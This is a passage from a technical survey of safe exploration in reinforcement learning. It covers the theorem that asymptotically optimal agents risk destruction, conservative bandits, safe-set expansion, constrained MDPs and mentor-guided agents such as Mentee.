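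Exploring this much can lose a lot of reward that a Bayes-optimal agent would keep. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one slot machine always pays 0.99, and exactly one of 100 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 100 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent plays only the first machine and loses 1 unit of reward compared with always playing the best one. Thompson sampling never plays the first machine, because every model it considers has a better one. It tries about half of the others before it finds the right one, and loses about 50 units even if it drops each machine after a single play.

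### BayesExp

Thompson sampling explores only in ways that would be optimal if some model were true. BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2014 and Leike later revised, sets out to learn for its own sake. It measures learning by information gain, which is how far new data move the agent's beliefs. If w(ν) is the probability of environment ν before the new data and w′(ν) the probability after them, then

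information gain = Σ_ν w′(ν) · log [w′(ν)/w(ν)].

This is the KL divergence between the new and the old beliefs, measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. If the robot steps through the door and finds world A, the probability of that world rises from 0.2 to 1, a gain of 2.32 bits. If it finds world B, the gain is 0.32 bits. The expected gain is 0.2 · 2.32 + 0.8 · 0.32, or about 0.72 bits.

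*AIXIjs* (2017) describes BayesExp as tracking two quantities, the highest reward it can expect and the most information it can expect to gain. If the expected information gain exceeds a threshold ε_t, the agent follows the most informative policy for one effective horizon. Otherwise it acts Bayes-optimally. The threshold falls towards zero over time. At the one-way door, the robot leaves once the threshold is below 0.72 bits, and the lock does not affect the calculation. A robot that gives world A a probability of only 0.001 still expects to learn 0.011 bits by leaving, so it also leaves, but later.

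Exploration becomes rare because the information an agent can expect to gain over its whole life is at most the entropy of its prior, a measure of its initial uncertainty. If the entropy is 10 bits, the agent can expect at most 100 bursts of exploration that are each expected to yield at least 0.1 bits. When the agent is not exploring, it expects to learn little from any plan, so its beliefs about the consequences of all plans are nearly correct. This makes BayesExp weakly optimal, provided the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

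BayesExp learns more than Thompson sampling. Leike and colleagues note that it eventually predicts the results of policies it does not follow, while Thompson sampling may never learn about actions that are not optimal under any of its models.

### Inq

Both agents commit to an exploratory policy for a whole horizon. Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, decides again at every step. Cohen and colleagues have it consider "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is the m-step policy with the highest expected information gain. At each step, Inq continues an expedition that could have begun k steps ago, or starts one if k = 0, with probability

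ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · (expected information gain) },

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. With the remaining probability it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The first term in the formula keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. One-step expeditions together get at most 1/2, two-step expeditions at most 1/6 and three-step expeditions at most 1/12. The k matters because an expedition is useful for the proof only if Inq has some chance of finishing it. The chance of each step depends on the gain expected when the expedition began, so it stays the same throughout, and Inq completes m steps with probability at least ρ^m. For any one three-step expedition, ρ is at most 1/36, so this bound is at most about 1 in 47,000.

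Such a small number is enough for the proof, which again relies on there being a limited amount to learn. Suppose that for some m, the probability ρ kept rising above a fixed number δ. Each time, the expected information gain would be at least δ/η, and Inq would complete the expedition with probability at least δ^m. Over an infinite life, Inq would then expect to gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible if its prior has finite entropy. So ρ goes to zero, which means that Inq expects to learn almost nothing more from even the most informative m-step plan. Its predictions about every m-step plan become accurate. If the horizon is bounded, some fixed m covers almost all of the discounted future, so the plan Inq considers best is nearly the best there is.

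This makes Inq strongly optimal in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem does not apply, because Inq chooses at random whether to explore. But Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy, random or not, can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, so Inq can run only with smaller classes of models.

The table shows which guarantee holds under each of the three kinds of discounting from the previous section.

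| Agent | Geometric (constant horizon) | e^(−√t)/√t (horizon grows like √t) | 1/(t(t+1)) (horizon grows like t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | optimal in mean | optimal in mean | optimal in mean |
| BayesExp | weakly optimal | weakly optimal, if the threshold does not fall too fast | no guarantee |
| Inq | strongly optimal | no proof | no proof |

The gaps in Inq's row may be impossible to fill. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, because the number of steps it has to predict could grow faster than it learns about them.

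They also tested a simplified Inq in gridworlds, where an agent moves between cells on a grid. One cell contained a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75. Over 50 simulations on a 10×10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20×20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling probably did worse because the agents could plan only six steps ahead. When it drew a model with the dispenser farther away than that, it moved at random, while the other two agents headed for cells they had not visited. The grids had no traps, so the experiment shows only how well the agents search when searching is harmless.

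### What can happen to such an agent

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and colleagues asked what happens to these agents in a dangerous environment. A robot's rounds through a building might take it past an open lift shaft with a barrier in front of it. If the robot pushes the barrier, there is a 1% chance that the barrier gives way and the robot falls.

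The theorem is about events, such as "the robot falls down the shaft", and about whether they stay within reach. An event is accessible infinitely often if the following four things exist:

- a situation that a program can recognise, and that occurs infinitely often (the robot is at the barrier);
- a plan that a program can carry out (push);
- a fixed number of steps k (here, one);
- a fixed probability ε above zero (here, 0.01), such that following the plan for k steps from that situation always causes the event with at least that probability.

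Otherwise the event "becomes inaccessible", as the fall does if the owner bricks up the shaft. An event also counts as inaccessible if it always remains possible but the best chance of causing it approaches zero.

The theorem relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption: in the true environment, the agent's value never approaches 1. This means that the agent's rewards never get arbitrarily close to the maximum for the bulk of its horizon. A robot that earns 0.95 at every step satisfies the assumption, and so does one that earns 1 at every second step. Designers could deliberately violate the assumption by giving the agent nearly maximal rewards forever. The agent could then stop exploring, but they remark that this would basically amount to freezing its policy.

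Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then for any event E, with probability 1, E either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The title of the paper comes from applying this to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues deliberately do not define destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Either definition would have awkward cases, such as an agent that arranges for a copy of itself to continue elsewhere after the original stops receiving anything. The theorem holds for every event, so the proof does not depend on the definition. To show that a precise definition exists, they suggest having a person read the agent's history and judge whether the agent seems to have been destroyed.

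An agent is "incapacitated", in their terminology, if it loses every means of bringing about its own destruction. The word makes little sense for a chess program, which could never destroy itself. They have in mind agents such as a person or an autopilot, which would have to lose most of their abilities to avoid every opportunity for self-destruction. They point out that a person can use even a pen for this, as staff at mental hospitals know.

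The theorem also applies to harm the agent does to others. For example, the event "the robot knocks a visitor down the shaft" must either happen or become inaccessible.

### The "Try Everything" lemma

The proof uses a lemma called "Try Everything". If a situation keeps recurring and a program can recognise it, then for every plan that a program can carry out and every number of steps m, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

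To see why, suppose the robot pushes the barrier exactly four times in its life.

1. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the fifth push. From then on, it pays the maximum reward of 1 at every step for ever.
2. This environment is computable, because the real one is computable and a program can count the pushes. So it belongs to the class in which the robot has to become optimal.
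3. The robot never makes the fifth push, so everything it sees and earns is the same in both environments.
4. Each time it stands at the barrier in the imagined environment, the best available value is 1, since one push would bring maximal rewards for ever. The robot's own value is the same as in the real environment, where the No Heaven Assumption keeps it from approaching 1.
5. The gap between the two values therefore does not go to zero, although the robot comes back to the barrier infinitely often. This contradicts strong optimality.

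So the robot cannot stop at four pushes, and the same argument rules out stopping at any other number. For a plan of m steps, the argument applies to each step in turn. The agent must take the first step infinitely often, so it is infinitely often in a position to take the second, and so on up to step m.

The argument holds however small a probability the agent assigns to the imagined environment. A Bayes-optimal agent might assign it a probability of one in a trillion and ignore it, but an agent with a guarantee for every environment in the class can't, because it may be in that environment.

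The theorem now follows. If destruction is accessible infinitely often, then in some recurring situation, some plan has at least a fixed chance ε of causing it. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. Its chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. At a 1% risk per try, the chance of survival is 37% after 100 tries and 0.7% after 500.

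A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, but only if the dangerous situation recurs at a positive fraction of all steps. A robot that passes the barrier once every thousand steps meets this condition. One that passes only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not, so it could leave the barrier alone and still be weakly optimal. This exception does not protect the agents described above, because Cohen and colleagues state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the "Try Everything" lemma, even in environments that violate the No Heaven Assumption.

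Leike and colleagues had already pointed out in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them "might contain hidden treasure".

### How much the theorem proves

The most practical objection is that the theorem puts no limit on how long the agent can survive. Suppose an agent pushes the barrier at step t with probability 1/t. Its chance of surviving the first million steps is 87%, and falls to one half only at around step 10^30. A designer can make exploration rarer still. Leike and colleagues describe a version of Thompson sampling that treats the agent's overall mixture of world models as one more model, with a prior probability close to 1, so the agent acts Bayes-optimally nearly all the time.

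The guarantee of optimality and the certainty of destruction both hold only in the limit, which may be too remote to matter. Anyone who dismisses the danger for that reason has no reason to value the guarantee. Leike and colleagues say that their results come without any rate of convergence, and that finite guarantees are probably impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions. In some environments, though, the danger comes early. Cohen and colleagues ran the three agents on 10×10 grids where each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and the agents explored until they fell into one. This is not surprising with so many traps, and it doesn't show how long such agents would survive where fatal mistakes are rare.

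A reader raised another objection in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion that one of the paper's authors started. The reader argued that the class of all computable environments includes worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, but people know this will not happen, so they can do well without such exhaustive exploration. The author replied that people are only "pretty sure" of it, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty lead to the same dilemma between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. He gave the example of slowing down some areas of science in case a discovery proves catastrophic.

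The lemma as stated does need a very large class, with an environment that rewards the fifth push, another that rewards the sixth, and so on without end, but a small class can be just as dangerous. Suppose an agent considers only worlds A and B, with the one-way door between the rooms. To become optimal in world A, it must leave the first room at some point with probability 1. Until it leaves, its experience is the same in world B, so it leaves there too with probability 1 and ends up in the trap. This requires only real doubt about what lies behind a door that locks, not a change in the laws of physics. An agent avoids the problem if it can rule out either the treasure or the trap beforehand, which requires knowledge it did not get by exploring.

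The theorem also allows for destruction to become inaccessible without harm to the agent. The owner who bricks up the lift shaft, for example, prevents the fall without harming the robot. Cohen and colleagues concede that an event could become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" unrelated to incapacity. Their claim that an agent without access to destruction has lost most of its abilities is therefore a judgement about advanced agents in the real world, which they do not prove. Catt, a co-author, summarises the result in his thesis as "essentially it will die", which leaves out the possibility that destruction becomes inaccessible. But harmless protection must cover every recognisable opportunity for destruction, and it must last for ever because the agent never stops exploring.

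Cohen and colleagues compare this with how people raise children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not its neck. By the time the protection ends, the child should know enough to recognize which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. An adult who has learned this permanently avoids trying some things, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do.

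One could also object that the guarantee has little value, since an agent in a trap counts as optimal. Cohen and colleagues themselves point out that even an agent that destroys itself at the first step is strongly optimal. In their later paper, they treat this weakness as a reason to take the theorem more seriously, because even a standard that counts a trapped agent as optimal is enough to lead an agent into a trap.

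### Regret and recoverable environments

Theorists more often require sublinear regret. Cohen and colleagues call this a much stronger requirement than asymptotic optimality, because the agent must eventually do as well as was possible from the beginning, not just as well as is possible from its current situation. Agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments were already well known to fall into traps when an environment has them. The theorem shows that weakening the requirement to asymptotic optimality does not solve this problem.

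Leike and colleagues worked out when the weaker property brings the stronger one with it. They call an environment recoverable if

sup_π | E^{π*}[V*(h_{<t})] − E^π[V*(h_{<t})] | → 0 as t → ∞.

Here π* is the optimal policy, V* is the best value attainable from step t on, and the supremum selects the policy π that does the most damage before step t. The condition means that an agent that behaves as badly as possible up to step t and optimally afterwards can expect almost the same value from then on as one that acted optimally all along. World B with a locking door violates this condition, because the best value stays at 0 in one room and 0.5 in the other.

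This recoverability condition differs from the one in Ryabko and Hutter's work, which concerns long-run average reward. With discounting, the time it takes to recover also matters. Suppose the two rooms in world B are joined by a corridor that takes ten unrewarded steps to walk. With γ = 0.99, a robot at the wrong end can achieve a value of at most about 0.45 instead of 0.5. This difference is the same at step 100 and at step one million, so the environment is not recoverable, even though the robot can always walk back. Under the weights e^(−√t)/√t, ten steps account for about 5% of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million. The difference in value therefore shrinks to zero, and the environment is recoverable. Leike and colleagues describe recoverability as a very strong assumption under geometric discounting.

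Their theorem guarantees sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable, the policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, and the discount weights are positive and decreasing, with a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. The result covers Thompson sampling. The theorem limits the horizon's growth because an agent with a faster-growing horizon could keep spending a fixed fraction of its life on exploration.

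Sublinear regret does not, in turn, imply asymptotic optimality in mean. Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines, one paying 0 and the other 1, and plays the one that pays 0 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret grows only logarithmically, but at each of those steps its value is at least 1 − γ below the best possible, so it is not asymptotically optimal in mean. Which requirement is stricter therefore depends on the environment. Sublinear regret can be easier to achieve when the agent can recover from its mistakes, but may be impossible when it can't. Asymptotic optimality can still be achieved in that case, even after the agent has fallen into a trap it can't escape.

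*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have linear regret, because discounting makes it short-sighted. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can either earn 0.5 per step forever or earn 1 per step for fifty steps and nothing afterwards. The second option has a value of 0.995, so the agent takes it, and after the fifty steps it earns 0.5 less per step than it would have with the first.

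### What to ask for instead

In the online discussion, another reader asked why the authors did not recommend Bayes-optimality instead. One of them agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one. But how much it explores depends on its prior, so it is not guaranteed to strike the right balance. He would start with a Bayes-optimal agent and have people guide it towards situations where it can learn with less risk.

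The paper illustrates the same trade-off with one author's childhood memory. He used to wonder whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous.

A third participant asked for a guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality that would still be useful in proofs and would not simply amount to maximising expected reward. The participant suggested comparing the agent only with strategies too simple to encode the single best answer, but doubted that this would work, because the obvious classes of simple strategies, such as those that run quickly, include some that pick the best answer by luck. The author had no good general answer either. His view of safe exploration was "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", and his only suggestion for a weaker guarantee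 was the result the paper proves for an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor and eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

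## Exploring conservatively without an expert

An agent that gives up the guarantee of eventual optimality no longer has to try everything. In conservative exploration, it follows a rule that keeps its performance or safety above a known level. The rule may limit how much reward the agent loses, which states it enters or how much harm it does, or it may require that the agent can return from the states it visits. Each rule relies on knowledge that the agent cannot safely get by exploring, so without an expert to ask, someone has to supply that knowledge beforehand.

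### A budget for exploration

Rules of this kind are simplest in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses between several actions, known as arms, and its choices never affect what the arms pay later. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of a company that wants to test new versions of its web page but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. The existing page is the default arm, with a known expected reward μ₀. If μ(s) is the expected reward of the arm played in round s, the rule is

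μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t for every round t.

The company's α is 0.1. The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Each play of the default arm adds αμ₀ to the budget, and each play of an arm that gives zero reward subtracts (1 − α)μ₀.

With α = 0.1, these amounts are 0.1μ₀ and 0.9μ₀, so nine plays of the default arm offset one play with no reward. After those ten plays, the total is 9μ₀, exactly 90% of what the default arm alone would have earned. A company with α = 0.01 would need 99 default plays for each such trial. Arms with higher rewards use up less of the budget. If the default arm yields 0.5 and α is 0.1, an arm that yields 0.4 uses up 0.05, which one default play restores, and an arm that yields at least 0.45 uses up nothing.

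The agent doesn't know a new arm's expected reward in advance. Wu and colleagues start from UCB ("upper confidence bound"), an optimistic algorithm that picks the arm with the highest expected reward consistent with the data. Their version, Conservative UCB, plays the arm UCB suggests if a pessimistic estimate of the budget would stay at or above zero, and otherwise plays the default. The estimate assumes that every new arm has the lowest expected reward consistent with the data. For an untried arm this is zero, so with α = 0.1 the agent first tries a new arm in round ten.

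Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule holds in every round and the regret after n rounds is at most of the order of

√(n · K · L) + K · L/(α · μ₀),

where K is the number of new arms and L grows only logarithmically with n. Ordinary UCB has a regret of the same order as the first term. The second term is what the agent loses by being careful, and it doubles if α is halved. A cruder strategy would play the default arm until the budget covers UCB's worst possible loss. That multiplies the main term by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 when α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5. In the worst case, no algorithm that obeys the rule can improve on Conservative UCB by more than a logarithmic factor.

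The rule applies to expected rewards, so bad luck can still push the company's actual revenue below 90%. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the agent actually receives, for uses such as health care and investment. It assumes a default arm with a known, constant reward. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the budget to problems in which an action's reward also depends on the circumstances of each round.

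### Budgets when actions have consequences

In a bandit problem, playing the default arm always rebuilds the budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that returning to the baseline policy may fail to do so in a Markov decision process, because exploration may have left the agent in a state where the baseline earns less than it would have if the agent had followed it from the start.

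This also makes the rule harder to state. A minimum on actual rewards is impossible to guarantee, because even an optimal policy can get low rewards by chance. A minimum on the long-run average does little to constrain rewards in the meantime. Garcelon and colleagues require the expected total reward of the sequence of policies the agent has followed to stay above (1 − α) times the baseline's expected total.

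Their algorithm, CUCRL2, adds a check to UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm described in the first section:

1. At the start of each round, it computes the same optimistic policy as UCRL2.
2. It estimates the lowest reward that this policy could earn according to the data, and adds similar low estimates for the policies it followed earlier.
3. If the total satisfies the rule even for the longest possible round, the agent follows the optimistic policy. Otherwise it follows the baseline for that round.

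The rule then holds at every step with high probability, and the regret still grows roughly as √T over T steps. The agent may have to follow the baseline for a number of steps that also grows as √T, whereas in bandit problems that number hardly grows.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated inventory problem, in which a manager decides each month how much stock to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. Plain UCRL2 learned faster than CUCRL2, but over the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps it often broke the rule, especially when α was small, while CUCRL2 never did.

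The proof assumes strict ergodicity, meaning that every policy eventually visits every state. This excludes even the two rooms with an unlocked door, since a robot that always stays in the first room never visits the second. Garcelon and colleagues don't know whether this assumption is necessary. They also assume that the baseline's performance is known, for example from a company's records, though the algorithm can use a pessimistic estimate instead.

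### Why a budget does not prevent an irreversible loss

Nine baseline episodes can make up for an episode without reward only if the next episode starts afresh. In world B, the robot gets no more reward once it goes through the one-way door. Suppose it applies the budget rule with α = 0.1 and stays in the first room for 900 steps before going through the door. By then it has earned 450 units, and the rule requires 0.45 per step, or 405 units so far, which leaves a budget of 45 units. This budget lasts for 100 steps behind the door. At step 1,000, the robot's total of 450 is exactly 90% of what the baseline would have earned, and after that it is permanently below the limit. The robot cannot return to the baseline once it has gone through the door, but the rule registers no violation for the next 100 steps.

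A rule that took the whole future into account would avoid this delay but could still allow a gamble. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of ending all reward forever and otherwise changes nothing. After this action, the agent can expect 95% of the baseline's reward, so it stays above the 90% limit at every later step. With α = 0.1, the rule even allows a single gamble with a 10% chance of losing everything, because in expectation that is no worse than a certain loss of a tenth of the reward. This may suit a company that averages its revenue over many visitors, but not a single robot that the gamble could destroy.

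### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel instead limit the risk of being stranded. Someone chooses a home state and a safety level δ, which is higher for safer exploration (in the bandit guarantee above, δ was the probability of failure). The agent may be recalled at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E[probability of reaching home from S_T] ≥ δ.

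The expectation covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Among the policies that pass such a test, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected reward plus exploration bonus.

The agent must use a single return policy for every environment it considers possible. Suppose the second room has two exits, one leading back to the first room and the other into a lift shaft, and the robot can't tell which is which. The robot knows that one exit leads back, but it has only a 50% chance of choosing that exit.

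Averaging the possible worlds can also make an action look safer than it is. Suppose the door either always opens from inside or never does, with equal probability. In the average of these two models, each attempt to open the door succeeds half the time, so the robot would have a 99.9% chance of opening it within ten attempts. The robot's real chance of getting back is 50%, however often it tries.

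Checking exactly whether a policy is δ-safe is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test that uses the average model and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. Any policy that passes is δ-safe, but some safe policies fail. In one of their examples, the agent has a 20% risk of being unable to return, and the test's estimate is about twice as high. The algorithm first computes the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that passes the test, and repeats both steps after every move.

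They tested the method with a simulated rover on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as the most cautious one. A rover that used the average model without the penalty did equally badly, even with δ = 0.98. The constraint helped exploration on this terrain, but the figures don't show what risk would be acceptable for a real rover. The algorithm treats the rover's current position as home each time it replans, so the safety level applies to each plan separately, and the risk can build up over many plans.

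The method relies on a prior that lets the agent learn about places before it visits them. The rover, for example, started with satellite data and could measure heights from a distance. The robot at the one-way door knows that it can't come back, so under this rule it never leaves the first room. The rule also doesn't prevent harm to others. A robot could knock a visitor down the lift shaft and still return home, unless the definition of "home" includes the visitor's condition.

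### Learning which actions can be undone

Other methods estimate from experience whether an action can be undone. Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed one in 2021 that uses the order in which states occur. If one state comes before another but never after it, the agent probably can't get back from the second to the first. Plaut and colleagues note that this work has no formal regret guarantee.

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) uses a simpler estimate. After each action, the agent records a 1 if it gets back to its earlier state within K steps and a 0 if it doesn't, and it keeps a running average for each action in each state. It then subtracts a penalty from the reward of actions that seem hard to undo. The method also has a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state if an action is much worse than expected.

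One test used a grid with a cliff along one edge. The agent lost 1 point for each step and 100 points for a fall, which also sent it back to the start. The baseline was Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state.

| Agent | Falls per episode | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.21 | −399.8 |
| With the reversibility penalty only | 2.38 | −427.5 |
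| With rollback only | 0.004 | −174.9 |
| Full method | 0.004 | −179.8 |

Rollback accounts for the whole improvement, and the reversibility penalty on its own made the results worse. The agent's routes did not become shorter, with episodes averaging 181 steps with Q-learning and 183 with the full method. The reported rewards are consistent if a rolled-back step carries no penalty, so the improvement comes from cancelling the penalties for falls.

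A second test, with a simulated taxi, shows the same thing more clearly. Q-learning made about 110 illegal attempts per episode to pick up or drop off a passenger. The full method reduced the recorded number to 0.07 but used about 112 rollbacks per episode. The agent apparently kept making bad moves about as often as before, and the rollbacks undid them.

Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that rollback requires a way to restore the previous state, which may be difficult outside a simulation. If the state can be restored, the action was not irreversible. The reversibility estimate doesn't have this problem, but the agent has to take an action to learn that it can't be undone. A pessimistic starting estimate, which treats most actions as irreversible until experience shows otherwise, worked best near the cliff but badly in the taxi test, because it penalised many harmless moves there. The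 results fit those of Shaik and Venkataraman, whose robot arms also avoided losses only when they learned with resets.

### Growing a region known to be safe

An agent can avoid testing dangerous actions if it can learn something about the surroundings of safe places without leaving them. SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system through experiments, uses this idea. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) explains that the algorithm starts with settings known to be safe for a flying robot and tries only settings it can already classify as safe. It picks the setting whose performance is most uncertain from those that might improve performance or enlarge the safe set.

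SafeOpt can jump from one setting to any other, but a robot has to travel through the states in between. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapt the method to this situation. Each state has an unknown safety value, which must be at least h. The agent models these values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at unmeasured places and says how uncertain each prediction is. Let l(s′) be the lowest plausible value at a known safe state s′, d(s, s′) the distance between s and s′, and L the largest possible change in safety per unit of distance. Then state s also counts as safe if

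l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

For example, if safety at the robot's position is 0.6 units above the threshold and can fall by at most 0.2 units per metre, everything within 3 metres is safe. If a measurement at the edge of this area shows that safety there is at least 0.3 units above the threshold, the safe area extends another 1.5 metres from that point.

Before entering a new state, the agent also checks that it can reach the state and get back to the earlier safe region through safe states. It then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain state that might enlarge the region, and measures that state.

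Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds the whole safely reachable region, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. The agent may never reach a safe area beyond a strip of dangerous ground. The proof assumes a safe starting region, known limits on how abruptly safety can change, and moves that always lead where the agent expects.

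In a simulation on a 120 m by 70 m section of Martian terrain, a rover using this method explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. Without the check for a way back, the rover soon got stuck, and without the safety threshold it crossed the rim of a crater and attempted an unsafe move. When it did not look specifically for states that might enlarge the region, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

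However, the experiment used much less cautious settings than the proof requires. Its margin of error was about 1.4 standard deviations on either side of each prediction, while the formula in the proof, with a 5% allowed chance of failure, would give hundreds by the end of the run. Turchetta and colleagues explain that they limited the risk at each iteration instead of over the whole run, because the stricter guarantee makes the agent very conservative. They also tuned the assumed smoothness to the terrain. The simulation is therefore evidence that the practical version can work, but the theorem does not apply to that version.

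### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps reward and harm separate. Each step has a reward r and a safety cost c, and in an episode of H steps the agent has to

maximise E[r_1 + … + r_H] subject to E[c_1 + … + c_H] ≤ d,

where d is the highest acceptable expected cost. High rewards can't make up for exceeding this limit, as they could if the designer simply subtracted the costs from the rewards.

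If the agent doesn't know the costs in advance, it can be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It considers only policies whose highest plausible cost is within the limit, and chooses the one with the highest plausible reward. (The agents in a later section are pessimistic about reward as well.) Data from each episode narrow the range of plausible costs, so the agent can consider more policies.

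Plaut and colleagues discuss algorithms by Liu and colleagues (2021) and Stradi and colleagues (2024) that are guaranteed to satisfy safety constraints the agent doesn't know at first. Both groups assume that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy, is reset periodically and observes the costs.

"Strictly safe" means that the policy stays below the limit with some room to spare, and the agent uses this room to explore. Suppose the limit is 1 per episode, the safe policy costs 0.6 and a new policy might cost as much as 5. If the agent follows the new policy in a randomly chosen fraction x of episodes, it has to satisfy

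0.6 · (1 − x) + 5x ≤ 1,

so x can be at most 1/11. If the data later show that the new policy costs at most 1.4, the agent can use it in half of all episodes. A safe policy that cost exactly 1 would leave no room for these trials.

Resets keep a bad episode from affecting the next one. Without them, the agent might have to start its next trial in a state from which even the safe policy exceeds the limit. The agent also has to observe costs to learn which policies it can rule in or out, but the most important cost may be a small probability of catastrophe. As Plaut and colleagues point out, the agent can observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. An agent that relied on counting catastrophes would need to cause several before it could estimate their probability well.

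Small risks of catastrophe can also add up across episodes even if a policy stays within the limit in each one, so the limit has to account for how many episodes the agent will run.

ActSafe (As and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to larger problems. It learns a probabilistic model of the environment and combines optimistic exploration with pessimistic safety constraints. Sorstkins and colleagues write that it limits the number of samples needed and also works with high-dimensional deep reinforcement learning. They attribute its safety to the cautious expansion of a safe set, so it belongs to the same family as the rover's method. It is a broader advance than *Learning to Undo*, whose experiments used only small tables and relied on rollback.

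### What takes the expert's place

Each method replaces the expert with something that designers have to provide before the agent starts.

| Method | What designers have to provide |
|---|---|
| Budget in a bandit problem | A default action that earns an acceptable reward |
| Budget in reinforcement learning | A baseline policy, and an environment in which every policy eventually visits every state |
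| Return-preserving exploration | A home state and a reliable prior over environments |
| Rollback | A way to restore the previous state |
| Safe-set expansion | A safe starting region, limits on how abruptly safety changes, and knowledge of where each move leads |
| Constrained Markov decision process | A strictly safe policy, resets and observable costs |

Much of this is expert knowledge in another form. Engineers may have spent years developing a baseline policy, and the rover depends on people who know which slopes it can climb. How well the agent is protected depends on what these people foresaw. For example, a height map doesn't show loose sand that could trap a rover on level ground. A later section discusses agents that can ask for help when they meet something unfamiliar.

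## Letting a mentor do the exploring

People can also supply knowledge during learning by acting for the agent on some steps. When the agent chooses to defer, a mentor picks the next action and the agent observes the result. This is exploration because the mentor may take an action that the agent's current beliefs do not favour, giving the agent data it would not have gathered alone. Since the mentor decides what to try, exploration is limited to actions that people trust the mentor to take safely. At the one-way door, a mentor who knows what is in the second room goes through in world A and stays put in world B, so the robot can find the better room without risking the trap.

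### How Mentee decides when to defer

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that works this way. They avoid the word "expert" because their results hold even if the mentor earns little reward. People only have to trust the mentor not to cause the kind of harm they fear, so the mentor should be a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. The mentor could also be an existing program that is safe but mediocre, and Mentee could learn to outperform it.

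Mentee keeps two sets of beliefs, one about the environment and one about the mentor. Its beliefs about the environment start as a prior over all computable environments, and it updates them after every step. Its beliefs about the mentor start as a prior over a list of possible mentor policies, and it updates them only after steps on which the mentor acted. Both priors must have finite entropy, and the mentor's actual policy must be on the list.

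To decide whether to defer, Mentee estimates how much it would learn if the mentor chose the next m actions. It predicts the mentor's actions by averaging over the possible mentor policies, and their results by averaging over the possible environments. It then calculates how much its joint beliefs about the mentor's policy and the environment would change, using the same measure of information gain as BayesExp and Inq.

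Suppose the robot at the door gives world A a probability of 20%. It also considers two possibilities equally likely, that the mentor never leaves the first room or that the mentor leaves with probability 0.2 at each step. It therefore expects the mentor to go through the door on the next step with probability 0.1. Going through would yield 0.72 bits about the environment on average, so letting the mentor take one step yields an expected 0.07 bits about the environment. Watching the mentor yields another 0.11 bits about the mentor, for a total of 0.18 bits. BayesExp would count the full 0.72 bits, because it would go through the door itself.

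Mentee defers with probability

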